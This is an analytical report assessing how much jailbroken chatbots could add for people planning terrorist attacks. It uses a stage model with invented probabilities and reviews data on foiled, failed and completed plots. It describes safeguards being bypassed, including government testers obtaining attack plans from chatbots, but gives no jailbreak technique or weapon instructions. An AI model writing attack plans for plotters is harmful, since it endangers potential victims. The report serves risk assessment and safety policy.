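# What jailbroken chatbots could and could not add for people planning attacks

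## What uplift means and how a plot can be divided into stages

A terrorist plot is a plan for a violent attack on which someone has taken at least one practical step. Most plots never reach the attack because the plotters lack skill, fail to get materials, lose their nerve, or come to the attention of police, relatives or informants. Chatbots are a new source of advice for plotters, and researchers disagree about how much this advice helps.

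There is no longer much doubt that a chatbot can write an attack plan. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, describes how its covert testers got such plans from four widely used chatbots within hours, though the underlying information was not new. But an attacker must also obtain the materials, avoid discovery while preparing, and carry out the plan.

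Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive, and that chatbots are closing the gap between capability and motive. Klempner works for Alice, an AI trust and safety company with a commercial interest in the problem. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin of Coventry University, in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel* (2026), are more sceptical. They see efficiency gains rather than new abilities, and point out that terrorists have usually preferred methods that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, takes an intermediate view and expects lower barriers to planning and recruitment but no sudden transformation.

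*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), by Thomas Renard and colleagues at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), analyses twelve violent plots in which the plotters had support from chatbots. These cases show that plotters use chatbots, but not whether the same people would have got just as far with a search engine.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a chatbot than with the means they would otherwise have used, which are called the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study similarly, as a comparison of people who have an AI system against a baseline such as internet access alone. It uses a related term, marginal risk, for the risk that a new release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

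The choice of baseline can decide the result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. The AI developer Reflection instead compared its new model with another company's existing model. In the small trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten people with each model worked on a plan in a biological-weapons scenario, with no laboratory work. The same chatbot could show a large advantage over the internet and none over a rival model, and both results would be correct. The first comparison helps show how far AI in general has changed what people can do, and the second helps show whether one more release matters.

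There is also no agreed size at which uplift becomes a concern. Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to extra precautions once a model reaches some threshold, and at least one of these sets its threshold at "material uplift". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the company never defines "material". Without a definition, if a plotter's chance of success rises from 2 percent to 3 percent, a reader could reasonably call the change large, because the chance has risen by half, or small, because it has risen by one percentage point.

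*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between helping someone create a plan and helping them improve one they already have, and finds that a model can be better at one than the other. A beginner with only a grievance needs help creating a plan, while someone with a flawed plan gains more from help improving it. A test that scores only new plans would miss this second kind of help.

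### Safeguards, jailbreaks and tacit knowledge

Companies try to keep chatbots from giving harmful help by training them to refuse, by filtering questions and answers, and by monitoring accounts. A jailbreak gets a chatbot to give answers that these safeguards are meant to prevent. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot monitor how people use it. Bengio and colleagues note that users can also remove many of the other safeguards.

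Getting past the safeguards is one event and succeeding with the help is another. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which deals with cyberattacks, makes the split explicit:

chance of succeeding with AI help = chance of getting access to the capability × chance of succeeding given access

The experts in that exercise estimated only the last term. Much confusion about jailbreaks comes from conflating access to an unguarded chatbot with what a person can do with it. A successful jailbreak is evidence about access, but only weak evidence about what the user could do next. A trial that gives every participant an unguarded chatbot tests what people can do with one, but provides little evidence about whether they could get access themselves.

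What the person could do next depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skill, like a cook's or a surgeon's, that people gain by practice or from a teacher and that is hard to put into written instructions. Much of Klempner's case for concern is that a chatbot may be able to explain why an attempt failed, as a mentor would and a manual cannot. Bengio and colleagues accept that AI systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. The CTC Sentinel article argues that the more alarming weapons still take a great deal of skill and knowledge to make and use. Both sides agree that access to written information was never the only barrier, but they disagree about how much of the remaining skill and knowledge a person can gain from a conversation with a chatbot.

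### A model of the stages

Risk analysts deal with questions like this by cutting an attack into stages and estimating each one. Murray and colleagues multiply four things: the number of people or groups who might mount a given kind of attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through every step, and the harm from a success. They set values for a world without AI first and then ask how AI would change each value. They developed the method on cyberattacks, but the structure carries over to physical ones. A stripped-down version, which counts attacks and leaves harm aside, looks like this:

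expected attacks = *N* × *k* × *m* × *u* × *e*

Here *N* is the number of people who try in a given period, *k* is the chance that a plotter has or acquires the know-how, *m* is the chance of getting the materials, *u* is the chance of remaining undiscovered, and *e* is the chance of carrying out the attack. Each chance applies to plotters who have passed the earlier stages, so *e* is the chance for people who already have the know-how and materials and have not been discovered.

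As an invented example, suppose *k* is 0.4, *m* is 0.5, *u* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. The product is 0.02, so 2 percent of plotters succeed. If 100 people try, the expected number of attacks is two.

If one barrier disappears completely, the chance *p* of passing that stage becomes 1 and the other stages stay as they were. The overall chance then grows by a factor of 1/*p*, which is the most that removing that barrier can add. The limits in the invented case are as follows.

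| Stage | Present chance of passing (invented) | Most that removing the barrier could multiply success by | Overall success if the barrier vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Materials | 0.5 | 2 | 4% |
| Remaining undiscovered | 0.2 | 5 | 10% |
| Execution | 0.5 | 2 | 4% |

If everyone had free access to a perfect teacher, the success rate would rise from 2 percent to at most 5 percent. If a chatbot gave more realistic help, raising the chance of success at the know-how stage from 0.4 to 0.6, the overall rate would rise from 2 percent to 3 percent.

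Using the chatbot may also make the plot easier to discover. The CTC Sentinel article mentions that a terrorist's use of these tools can give advance warning or leave evidence. If it cuts the chance of remaining undiscovered from 0.2 to 0.15, the chance of overall success is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5, or 2.25 percent, and most of the gain from better know-how is lost. At 0.13, the plotter would be slightly worse off than with no chatbot. Whether this happens in practice depends on who sees the conversations and what they do about them, and it would not apply in the same way to a model running on the plotter's own computer.

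The ceiling is reassuring only where the present chance is fairly high. If one plotter in a hundred could master some technique, removing that barrier could multiply success a hundredfold. This is a large part of why the same chatbot can look like a minor matter to someone thinking about simple attacks and a grave one to someone thinking about biological weapons. (The hundredfold is still a limit. Someone who has mastered the technique must get through every other stage.)

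Small gains at several stages can also combine into a large one. If each of the four invented chances rises by a fifth, overall success goes from 2 percent to a little over 4 percent, because four factors of 1.2 multiply to about 2.07. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson made a more formal version of this argument about biological attacks in 2020. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that they assumed events and actors follow a power-law distribution, in which a few cases are far larger than the rest, and showed that making several steps easier has much the same effect as reducing the number of steps. On this view, a tool should not be dismissed just because it makes no single step easy.

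### Where the model goes wrong

Multiplying the average chances of passing each stage works only if each later average is measured among people who passed the earlier stages. In another example with invented numbers, half of all plotters are competent and have a 0.8 chance of passing each of two stages, while the other half are incompetent and have a 0.2 chance. The average across all plotters is 0.5 at each stage, and 0.5 × 0.5 suggests that 25 percent pass both. The correct figure is 34 percent, because most of the people who reach the second stage are competent. An analyst who took the two averages from separate studies and multiplied them would underestimate how many succeed in this example.

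*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also acknowledges that treating each step as a plain success or failure misses partial successes that change the odds of later steps. The same is true of physical plots. Someone might learn enough to believe they are ready and then fail during the attack, so a weakness in know-how would appear in the figures as a weakness in execution. A chatbot that gives confident but faulty advice could produce this pattern, with *k* appearing to rise while *e* falls.

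*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows how much these problems can matter. It uses two methods to estimate the chance that one type of cyberattack runs to completion. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate phases gives 0.084, while basing the estimate on an AI system's performance on a test of the full chain gives 0.60. These should be the same quantity, but they differ about sevenfold, and the paper leaves the gap as an open question. Compounding error could explain much of it. If an analyst underestimates each of four stages by a factor of 1.5, the product is too low by a factor of about five. It seems wise to use the stage model to ask which barrier matters and whether a change would raise or lower the chance of success, and to put little trust in any overall percentage it produces.

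The formula covers one kind of attack, but a real plotter who finds it too hard may switch to something simpler. According to the CTC Sentinel article's reading of the history, terrorists mostly use whatever is at hand. A chatbot can add little to a simple method that already needs almost no know-how, but better advice might draw some people from simple attacks towards ambitious ones. Suppose a simple attack succeeds 10 percent of the time and does one unit of harm, while an ambitious one succeeds 2 percent of the time and does four. The expected harm is 0.10 for the simple attack and 0.08 for the ambitious one. If the ambitious attack's chance of success rose to 3 percent, its expected harm would be 0.12. Plotters who switched would then carry out fewer successful attacks but do more harm on average, so a count of attacks would be misleadingly reassuring.

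The worked example held *N*, the number of people who try, fixed at 100, but easier planning may bring in people who would never have started. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes this point about AI help with strategy, which could affect both how many people are able to attack and how often they try. Klempner proposes a rule that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort a plot demands doubles. Taken literally, halving the effort would double the number who persist. The rule is too neat to treat as a measurement, but the direction is plausible, and the effect need not be big to matter. In the example where the chatbot also raised the risk of discovery, the chance of success was 2.25 percent, which means 2.25 attacks if 100 people try and about three if 134 do.

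Time saved is also most naturally counted as a change in the number who try. Producing in an afternoon what once took a month of reading does not by itself change any of the four chances. It matters if fewer people give up along the way, if the same people try more often, or if shorter preparation leaves less time for someone to notice. Sceptics summarise the effect as "efficiency gains rather than new capabilities", which describes the effect on one plotter fairly well but may understate the effect on a large number of them.

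### Four kinds of plotter

There is no single value of *k* or *u* for plotters in general, because the people in question differ so much.

Klempner worries most about the lone novice, someone acting alone without training in the task, and cites research finding that just over half of the lone actors in plots and attacks between 1990 and 2012 were socially isolated. A chatbot could help such a person because know-how is often a barrier and they have nobody to ask when something goes wrong. If the novice's chance of acquiring the know-how for some method is 0.1, perfect advice could raise that chance at most tenfold. The novice would also have to obtain materials and find the nerve to act, both without help.

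Members of a small cell can share the work and fill gaps in each other's skills, so each has less need of a chatbot. But having more members may make the plot harder to keep secret. In a made-up example, if each of four members had a 90 percent chance of not giving the plot away, and these chances were independent, the group would keep its secret about 66 percent of the time. A chatbot that replaced a human accomplice would therefore affect secrecy as well as know-how, and a trial that measures only the quality of answers would not measure the effect on secrecy.

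For an organised armed group such as Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in Nigeria, several terms in the formula mean something different. The group already has weapons and experienced fighters. The army it is fighting knows that it exists, so secrecy matters for each operation rather than for the organisation. It also attacks repeatedly. If a group mounts 200 operations a year and better advice raises the success rate from 50 percent to 55 percent, it carries out ten more successful attacks, yet a trial with twenty participants could hardly detect that improvement. Former members of Boko Haram told Juelich (2026), in interviews for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, that they began using AI years ago. However, access is far from universal in such conflicts. According to the CTC Sentinel article, only 13 percent of people in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat,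 used the internet in 2025.

A trained scientist is nearly the opposite of the lone novice. If *k* is already 0.9, perfect advice could raise the chance of success by only about a ninth, though a chatbot might still save an expert time or help with a neighbouring speciality. The public has been safe from people with this training mostly because very few of them want to kill anyone. *Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that centres on this point. He argues that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who would like to use one overlap little or not at all, and that AI could give the second group the skills of the first.

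In terms of the formula, Karnofsky claims that *N* and *k* have been high in different populations, and that a chatbot could raise *k* in the population where intent already exists. The argument is strongest if know-how is the main thing those people lack. It weakens to the extent that the scientist also has things that a conversation can't provide, such as hands-on skill, a laboratory, and a plausible reason for being in it. Bengio and colleagues describe an unsettled debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make experts more efficient or enable novices.

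## What the record of foiled, failed and completed plots shows

The probabilities in the stage model were invented, but researchers have spent more than twenty years collecting records of real plots. These records give a fair idea of how often police and others stop a plot. They show much less about how often plotters lacked the skill to succeed, the barrier a chatbot's advice would be most likely to lower.

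### What counts as a plot

For a long time, the standard sources left out most plots. Dahl (2011) notes in *The Plots that Failed* that the US government's public incident database excluded failed and foiled attacks. The Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland included failed attacks, but not plots that police broke up before the attempt. Researchers had to collect the missing cases by hand from press reports, court records and official statements.

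Petter Nesser of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment began compiling a chronology of jihadist plots in Europe in 2003. In a 2019 lecture published by the University of Oslo, he says he includes every attack that was launched. He includes a foiled plot only with sound evidence of jihadist intent, a specific target (or a clear official statement that an attack was coming) and material steps such as getting weapons or filming the site. He then grades each plot by how well the sources document the perpetrator, the target and the preparations. Category 1 plots have good evidence on all three, and category 2 plots on two. Category 3 plots are uncertain on all three, and he excludes them from his analysis.

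The *Islamist Terrorism in Europe Appendix* (2015), a published version of the chronology, has examples of both extremes from 1996. A car bomb that French police found and disarmed in Lille in March, three blocks from a G7 meeting, is listed as a category 1 plot. A car full of explosives linked to the same gang, which Belgian police intercepted in January, is listed as category 3.

Researchers also define "failed" and "foiled" differently. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a research brief by Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson for START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, separates them by cause. A plot failed if the plotters made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds, and was foiled if someone else intervened. The Oslo lecture uses "foiled" for both. In *American jihadi terrorism*, Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016)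 separate them by timing and call a plot failed if the perpetrator or the police stopped it in its final stages. A plot that ends when police arrest an armed attacker at the target is therefore foiled by the START definition but failed by that of Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues.

Even a completed attack is hard to define. On Christmas Day 2009 a man set off an explosive device on an airliner. The US National Counterterrorism Center recorded an attack because the device went off, while Dahl recorded a failure because it killed nobody and did no significant damage. START can give one plot several labels, and it calls a plot "completed" if the plotters went through with the final step, whether or not it worked.

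### How plots end

Dahl's list has 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets at home and abroad, from 1987 to October 2010. Outside intervention, mostly by police and intelligence agencies, stopped 128 of them. In 15 others the plotters attempted an attack but failed, and in nine they called it off. For the remaining 24, the public sources were too thin or contradictory to establish why the plot did not succeed. The list contains no successful attacks, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Dahl also acknowledges that a factor common in foiled plots might be just as common in successful ones.

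START's data include 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017. Fifteen succeeded completely and another ten succeeded in part, so about one in five achieved at least some of what the plotters intended. Outside intervention wholly or partly foiled 82 percent. The plotters' own mistakes or changes of heart played a part in only 16 plots, and just six of those failed completely without outside intervention. The project also collected data on 314 plots in allied countries, for which the brief gives no success rate.

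Much of the evidence for Europe comes from one chronology. *Chronology of Jihadism in Western Europe 1994–2007* (Nesser, 2008) contains the first part, and *Toward an Increasingly Heterogeneous Threat* (Nesser, 2014) extended it to 2013 and found that plots had become more frequent. *Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe* (Jordan, 2012) examined 85 incidents from 2001 to 2010 but drew partly on the same chronology, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than if their data were independent. The count used in *Exploring the Continuum of Lethality* had reached 246 plots and launched attacks by the end of 2016.

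*Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), which presents the public dataset that succeeded this work, reports that counting only attacks would miss 58.2 percent of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe, which works out to about 1.4 foiled plots for every attack. The Oslo lecture had earlier put the figure at about 50 percent for Europe and 75 percent for the United States, and described these as two and three foiled plots per attack. The American figures are consistent with each other, but the European ones are not, because 50 percent means one foiled plot per attack and two per attack would mean 67 percent.

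The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), from the EU's police agency Europol, gives more recent totals for all ideologies. It lists 45 attacks in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 foiled and three failed. Authorities foiled 15 of the 24 jihadist attacks but none of the 12 left-wing and anarchist ones, which mostly damaged buildings and vehicles.

| Source | What it counts | How the plots ended |
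|---|---|---|
| Dahl | 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets, 1987–2010 | 73% stopped by others, 9% failed in execution, 5% called off, 14% unknown |
| START | 121 jihadist plots against the United States, 1993–2017 | 82% at least partly foiled, 21% at least partly successful, 13% at least partly failed (categories overlap) |
| *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset* | Jihadist plots and attacks in Western Europe | 58% foiled, 42% launched |
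| Europol, all ideologies | 45 attacks in the EU, 2025 | 49% completed, 44% foiled, 7% failed |
| Europol, jihadist only | 62 attacks in the EU, 2023–2025 | 68% foiled, 32% completed, none failed |

Europol's *Annex 4 Methodology* (2017) explains that the statistics include only incidents that member states report as terrorism, and national practice differs. The 2023 total of 120 attacks also includes 70 separatist attacks that France reported in one batch, 26 of which took place in 2021 and 2022, so the drop to 58 in 2024 is partly due to late reporting.

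START also recorded how far each plot got, which bears more directly on the stage model. Of the 114 plots with enough information, 14 got no further than stating an intention, 30 ended while the plotters were trying to acquire the means, two ended during practice and 26 ended with a plan in place. The remaining 42 reached the final step, but the authorities had known about 12 of them since the plotters first expressed their intent. In most of those 12, an undercover officer had supplied a weapon that could not work.

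The other 30 plots came to light only as the plotters carried them out. If nearly all of START's 25 full and partial successes are among them, as seems likely, plotters who reached the last step undiscovered had at least partial success about five times in six. In the stage model, *e* was high for these people and *u* was low for plotters in general. Those who got that far had mostly picked methods within their reach, so their success rate doesn't show that execution is easy. START found more armed assaults among the successes and more bombings among the foiled plots.

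### What happens when researchers count only attacks

Many studies of what causes terrorism measure it by the number of attacks. Using data on jihadism in Europe, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2025) found in *Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism* that common research designs can give different results depending on whether the researcher counts plots or attacks. They use the term "plot attrition" for the tendency of plots to derail, whether through police intervention or for other reasons.

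According to the Oslo lecture, British authorities foiled 74 percent of jihadist plots and French authorities 41 percent. If each country faced 100 plots, Britain would suffer 26 attacks and France 59. A researcher with only the attack data would conclude that France's jihadist problem was more than twice as large as Britain's, and might look for the cause in French society or integration policy.

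Hegghammer and Ketchley found that adjusting for how capable each state's security services are does not solve the problem. One likely reason is that attrition also varies between kinds of plot within a country. The lecture cites a 2016 Norwegian study in which lone plotters in Europe went undetected in 57 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for groups. A single capability score for each country would not capture that difference. Attack data also understate the role of people with combat experience. From 2014 to 2017, foreign fighters were involved in six of the 39 attacks by Islamic State supporters in Europe and in 14 of their 42 foiled plots.

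Attack statistics could hide the effect of chatbots if chatbots led to more plots but also left evidence that helped foil them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the number of plots rose from 100 to 130 a year and the share foiled rose from 60 to 70 percent. The number of attacks would fall from 40 to 39, so the annual totals would barely change.

### How long plots last

The start of a plot is usually harder to date than its end, which is an arrest or an attack. *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) therefore sets an earliest and a latest plausible start for each plot. In the plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, for example, the earliest start is 3 January 2006, when the group trained with firearms, and the latest is 11 August 2006, when one member scouted the base. The arrests came on 7 May 2007, so the plot lasted between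 269 and 489 days.

Kaplan found 35 jihadist plots against Americans that ended between September 2001 and June 2011, and could bracket the start of 30. He assumed that each plot was equally likely to have begun on any day within its bracket. If *S*(*x*) is the chance that a plot lasts longer than *x* days, the likelihood of a plot ending when it did is

[*S*(end − latest start) − *S*(end − earliest start)] ÷ (latest start − earliest start)

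He then corrected for plots that would have fallen outside the study, since a long plot begun in 2010 might not have surfaced by June 2011, and looked for the curve that made the 30 observed cases most likely. The one he chose treats a plot as two phases of equal average length, such as settling on a target and method and then arranging and carrying out the attack:

*S*(*x*) = (1 + μ*x*)e^(−μ*x*), with μ = 0.00741 per day

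Under this curve, plots last a mean of 2/μ, or 270 days, with a standard error of about 40 days, and 95 percent last between 33 and 750 days. A second estimate of the mean, which assumed no particular shape for the curve, was 268 days. Kaplan estimated that two or three plots were under way at any time, since about three started each year and each lasted about three-quarters of a year on average.

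This is the time until somebody ended the plot, which may be quite different from the time the plotters needed. Police arrests ended 28 of the 35 plots. An early arrest makes a plot look shorter than it would have been, while long surveillance makes it look longer. In the Fort Dix case, the FBI watched the group for 15 months. The data don't include plots that fizzled out.

The two-phase curve also has only about 2 percent of plots ending within a month, which allows for almost no impulsive attacks. That was reasonable for the cases Kaplan had, but may not suit later ones. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, counted 25 plots in Europe between January 2014 and June 2019 by people whom the authorities had prevented from joining jihadists abroad. Eight became attacks, and some of the attackers struck quickly and crudely, without careful planning.

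Still, the 270-day average helps show how much difference a chatbot could make by saving time. Saving a plotter a month of reading would shorten the average plot by about a ninth. That would help somewhat in staying unnoticed, but most of the waiting and exposure would remain.

### Whether thwarted plotters resemble killers

Gruenewald and colleagues used a database of extremist crime in the United States to test whether thwarted plotters were as capable as people who went on to kill. If they were, nearly every foiled plot was a narrow escape. They compared deadly jihadist attacks between 1990 and 2014 with unsuccessful plots, which they included only if the plotters had been indicted and had taken an overt step such as buying a weapon. For most comparisons they left out the 2002 Beltway sniper shootings, which would have dominated the figures for killings.

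The unsuccessful plots and the deadly attacks differed considerably in weapons and targets. Bombs were the chosen weapon in 67 percent of the plots and 8 percent of the attacks. Ordinary citizens were the target in fewer than 20 percent of the plots and more than 62 percent of the attacks. At least one person had gone abroad to train or fight in 23 percent of the plots and about 38 percent of the attacks, but this difference was not statistically significant. Gruenewald and colleagues see reasons to doubt that the thwarted plotters and the killers are the same sort of people, and suggest that the plotters may have lacked knowledge and skill, or just resources and opportunity.

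The doubt seems justified, but the reason for the difference is less certain than the difference itself. A would-be bomber has to gather materials and build something, which takes time and gives other people a chance to notice, while a gunman may need only a gun. Two equally able people could therefore have different outcomes because of the weapon they chose. The database also has few deadly cases, with five killings and 109 unsuccessful plots between 2006 and 2010.

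Changes in policing complicate the comparison further. The database records an average of fewer than two incidents a year before the attacks of September 2001 and about 18 a year afterwards. Some of the increase is probably real, but the FBI also gained new powers and began to intervene much earlier. Many of the people it arrested in the later period might have gone unnoticed in the 1990s.

### What the data cannot separate

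Some people decide to attack, find the preparation too hard or too frightening, and stop without anyone hearing of it. Dahl found only nine plots that the plotters had called off themselves, and notes that such cases rarely become known.

These missing cases could change the results greatly. Suppose that for each of START's 121 plots, plotters abandoned another that was never recorded. The share with any success would fall from 21 percent to about 10 percent. The share in which the plotters' own shortcomings or second thoughts played a part would rise from 13 percent to 57 percent, and police would no longer appear to be the main reason plots don't succeed. Nobody knows how many plots are abandoned, and the number can't be found in public records.

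Other cases perhaps should not be in the data. Dahl's examples of foiled plots include the Lackawanna Six, men from near Buffalo, New York, who had trained at an al-Qaeda camp in 2001 but were not planning any attack when the FBI arrested them. Dahl also points out that terrorists talk about far more operations than they could ever mount. Khalid Shaikh Mohammed, who planned the September 2001 attacks, claimed a part in at least 30 plots. Unlike adding abandoned plots, excluding hopeless ones raises the success rate. If 40 of the plots that START counts as foiled never had a chance, the success rate among the remaining 81 would be 31 percent.

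Even a complete list of plots would not show whether the foiled ones would have worked, the difficulty that matters most for assessing chatbots. In September 2025, according to Europol, two young men in Belgium were trying to make explosives to attack a public figure when their internet searches gave them away. A dataset would record the case as foiled, but the arrest came before anyone could learn whether the explosives would work. Statisticians call such an arrest a competing risk, because it ends the plot and prevents anyone from observing what else would have ended it later.

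The shares can then make lack of skill look much less important than it is, as an invented example shows. Of 100 plots, half are by people who lack the skill to succeed. Police stop 80 before skill comes into play, catching skilled and unskilled plotters at the same rate. Of the remaining 20, the ten unskilled plots fail and the ten skilled ones succeed. The record therefore shows 80 percent foiled, 10 percent failed and 10 percent completed. If a chatbot gave everyone the missing skill and nothing else changed, successful attacks would double from ten to 20.

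The same record could also come from 100 plots in which only ten plotters lacked the skill, if police stopped 80 of the 90 able plotters and none of the unable ones. Supplying the missing skill would still add at most ten attacks, but it is hard to believe that police would miss all the people least likely to succeed. Between such extremes, we cannot tell how much skill the foiled plotters had from the shares of foiled, failed and completed plots alone. We also need evidence about individual plots, including what the plotters had managed to make or learn by the time they were arrested.

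### Lone attackers and simple weapons

Recent attacks in Europe have needed very little skill. Lone adults carried out all nine completed jihadist attacks in the EU in 2025, eight with knives and one with a car. The attacks killed five people and injured 81, with the car attack in Munich accounting for two of the deaths and 57 of the injuries. Across all ideologies, lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with a bladed weapon. Europol's tables list no failed jihadist attacks from 2023 to 2025, as one would expect if most attackers use weapons that rarely malfunction.

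This pattern comes partly from which plots police stop. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset* finds that while attacks shifted towards small operations by individuals, networks kept planning larger ones, which are missing from attack data because the authorities kept foiling them. The Oslo lecture gives the example of seven men whom Dutch police arrested in 2018 over an alleged plan to attack a public event with automatic weapons and explosives.

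Lone actors are also common among the plots that did not succeed, so police success is not the whole explanation. eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*, a summary of Europol's previous annual report, attributes 20 of the 24 jihadist attacks of 2024 to lone actors. Of the 24, 18 were foiled, so at least 14 of the foiled plots involved one person. Many plotters are also very young. An article in CTC Sentinel (2025) examines 44 minors whom European authorities had arrested since 2022 over planned jihadist attacks, before they could act.

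Working alone seems to improve the odds of success. In START's American data, two-thirds of plots involved one person, but most of these people had guidance or company, sometimes from an informant they took for a fellow believer. Those who were truly alone, or possibly so, had some success in 63 percent of cases. That figure is consistent with 12 out of 19, which would leave about 13 successes among the other 102 plots. The numbers are small, and people who tell nobody may also choose easier attacks, so working alone may explain only part of the difference.

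What a chatbot could add depends partly on why so many attackers use knives. Some may prefer a knife, and better technical advice would change little for them. Europol suggests that others may choose simple attacks because they have limited experience or lack a network to provide resources and guidance. It notes that jihadists in the EU continued to discuss complex methods that they had neither the experience nor the contacts to attempt. A chatbot might provide some of the missing guidance, but if it led these people to attempt more complex attacks, they would be attempting the kind of plot that the authorities have been best at stopping.

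## Know-how, planning and resolve in conventional attacks

A chatbot can help a plotter only with things that words can convey. How much that covers is easier to study for conventional weapons (knives, vehicles, firearms and bombs) than for biological or chemical ones, because attackers have used conventional weapons more often.

### What manuals could teach

In the 2000s some analysts thought the internet had already solved terrorists' training problem. *The Internet: A Virtual Training Camp?* (Stenersen, 2008) cites a 2006 study by Gabriel Weimann that called the internet an "online terrorism university", and describes claims that recruits could take courses there and send questions to online trainers.

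Kenney (2010) disagreed in *Beyond the Internet*, arguing that the internet spreads technical knowledge (*techne*) well but practical skill (*metis*) badly. A writer can set out techne in explicit steps, but people develop metis by doing the thing themselves. Metis is close to tacit knowledge, but it also includes knowing how a particular place works.

Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, police and intelligence officials. His *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) concludes that terrorists learnt mostly through hands-on training from other terrorists, with only a small role for the internet. His later National Institute of Justice article, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), compares two British cases. The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 had far more education than the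 petty criminals who bombed London's transport system in 2005, but were worse at making bombs.

Metis gained in one place can also be of little use in another. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the September 2001 hijackers, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia. Al-Qaeda originally wanted them as pilots, but they struggled even to rent a flat in California and depended on English-speaking residents for help. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years and spoke English.

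Kenney also writes that plotters who practise expose themselves to surveillance, while those who don't practise make mistakes that an alert police officer may notice. In the stage model, practising to raise *k*, the chance of having the know-how, may therefore lower *u*, the chance of remaining undiscovered. Advice that replaced practice would remove this trade-off, so it matters a good deal whether a chatbot can provide it.

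Judging bombers' skill by whether their bombs worked risks being circular. The fieldwork also covered jihadists in two countries, years before useful chatbots existed. Still, the claim that people with instructions often could not carry them out fits the other evidence from the period.

### Training and outcomes in Western Europe

For each of the 85 jihadist incidents in his study, Jordan recorded whether anyone involved had attended a training camp or fought abroad. At least one person had in 29 incidents, and he found no evidence of it in the other 56. Of the 85, security forces stopped 63 before an attempt, 19 failed and three succeeded.

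Jordan does not compare the outcomes of trained and untrained plotters, and the three successful attacks don't show whether training makes success more likely. Two of the London bombers of 2005 had trained in Pakistan. Jordan lists no camp for the Madrid train bombers of 2004, who according to Kenney relied on local knowledge and on contacts and experience from drug trafficking. The third attack, the murder of the Dutch film director Theo van Gogh in 2004, needed little technical skill.

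He does compare plotters by their links to a larger organisation, which could provide training, instructions or materials. His percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Plotters | Incidents | Stopped before an attempt | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells linked to an organisation | 41 | 34 | 5 | 2 |
| Independent cells | 29 | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Lone actors | 15 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

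Lone actors were the most likely to reach an attempt but the least likely to succeed. Jordan suggests that people without ties to a group are harder to detect but lack professionalism and expert support. This is what we would expect from Kenney's argument. It is also the best historical reason to worry about chatbots, because a chatbot might appear to offer the expert support they lack.

The numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. One man in Italy was responsible for four of the nine failures by lone attackers. Jordan's "failed" category also includes plotters whom police caught on the verge of attacking, and a woman who stabbed a British member of parliament in 2010, because her victim survived. Neither kind of failure necessarily reflects a lack of know-how.

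The figures give a rough upper limit on what better know-how could have added. If it had turned all 19 failures into successes while police stopped the same 63 plots, there would have been 22 successful attacks instead of three, about seven times as many. That is surely far too high, but when successes are this rare, advice that helped only a few plotters could make a large proportional difference. Turning just three of the 19 failures into successes would have doubled the total.

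### Simple and complex attacks

About two-thirds of the plotters in Jordan's study used or planned to use explosives. He thinks they chose bombs for the casualties and publicity, even though knives and guns would have been easier. By 2025, the completed jihadist attacks in the EU were all simpler, carried out with knives or a car.

A chatbot has little to offer someone planning an attack of that kind, because know-how is rarely the obstacle. By Jordan's own account, such attacks require an attacker cool-headed enough to get close to the victim.

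A complex attack has more technical steps that can fail, and small gains multiply across them just as they do across the stages of a plot. If a hypothetical attack needs six steps, and advice raises the chance of getting each one right from 80 to 90 percent, the chance of getting all six right roughly doubles, from about 26 to about 53 percent. Modest improvements in know-how therefore matter much more for a complex attack than for a simple one, provided that the plotter gets the materials and the police don't intervene.

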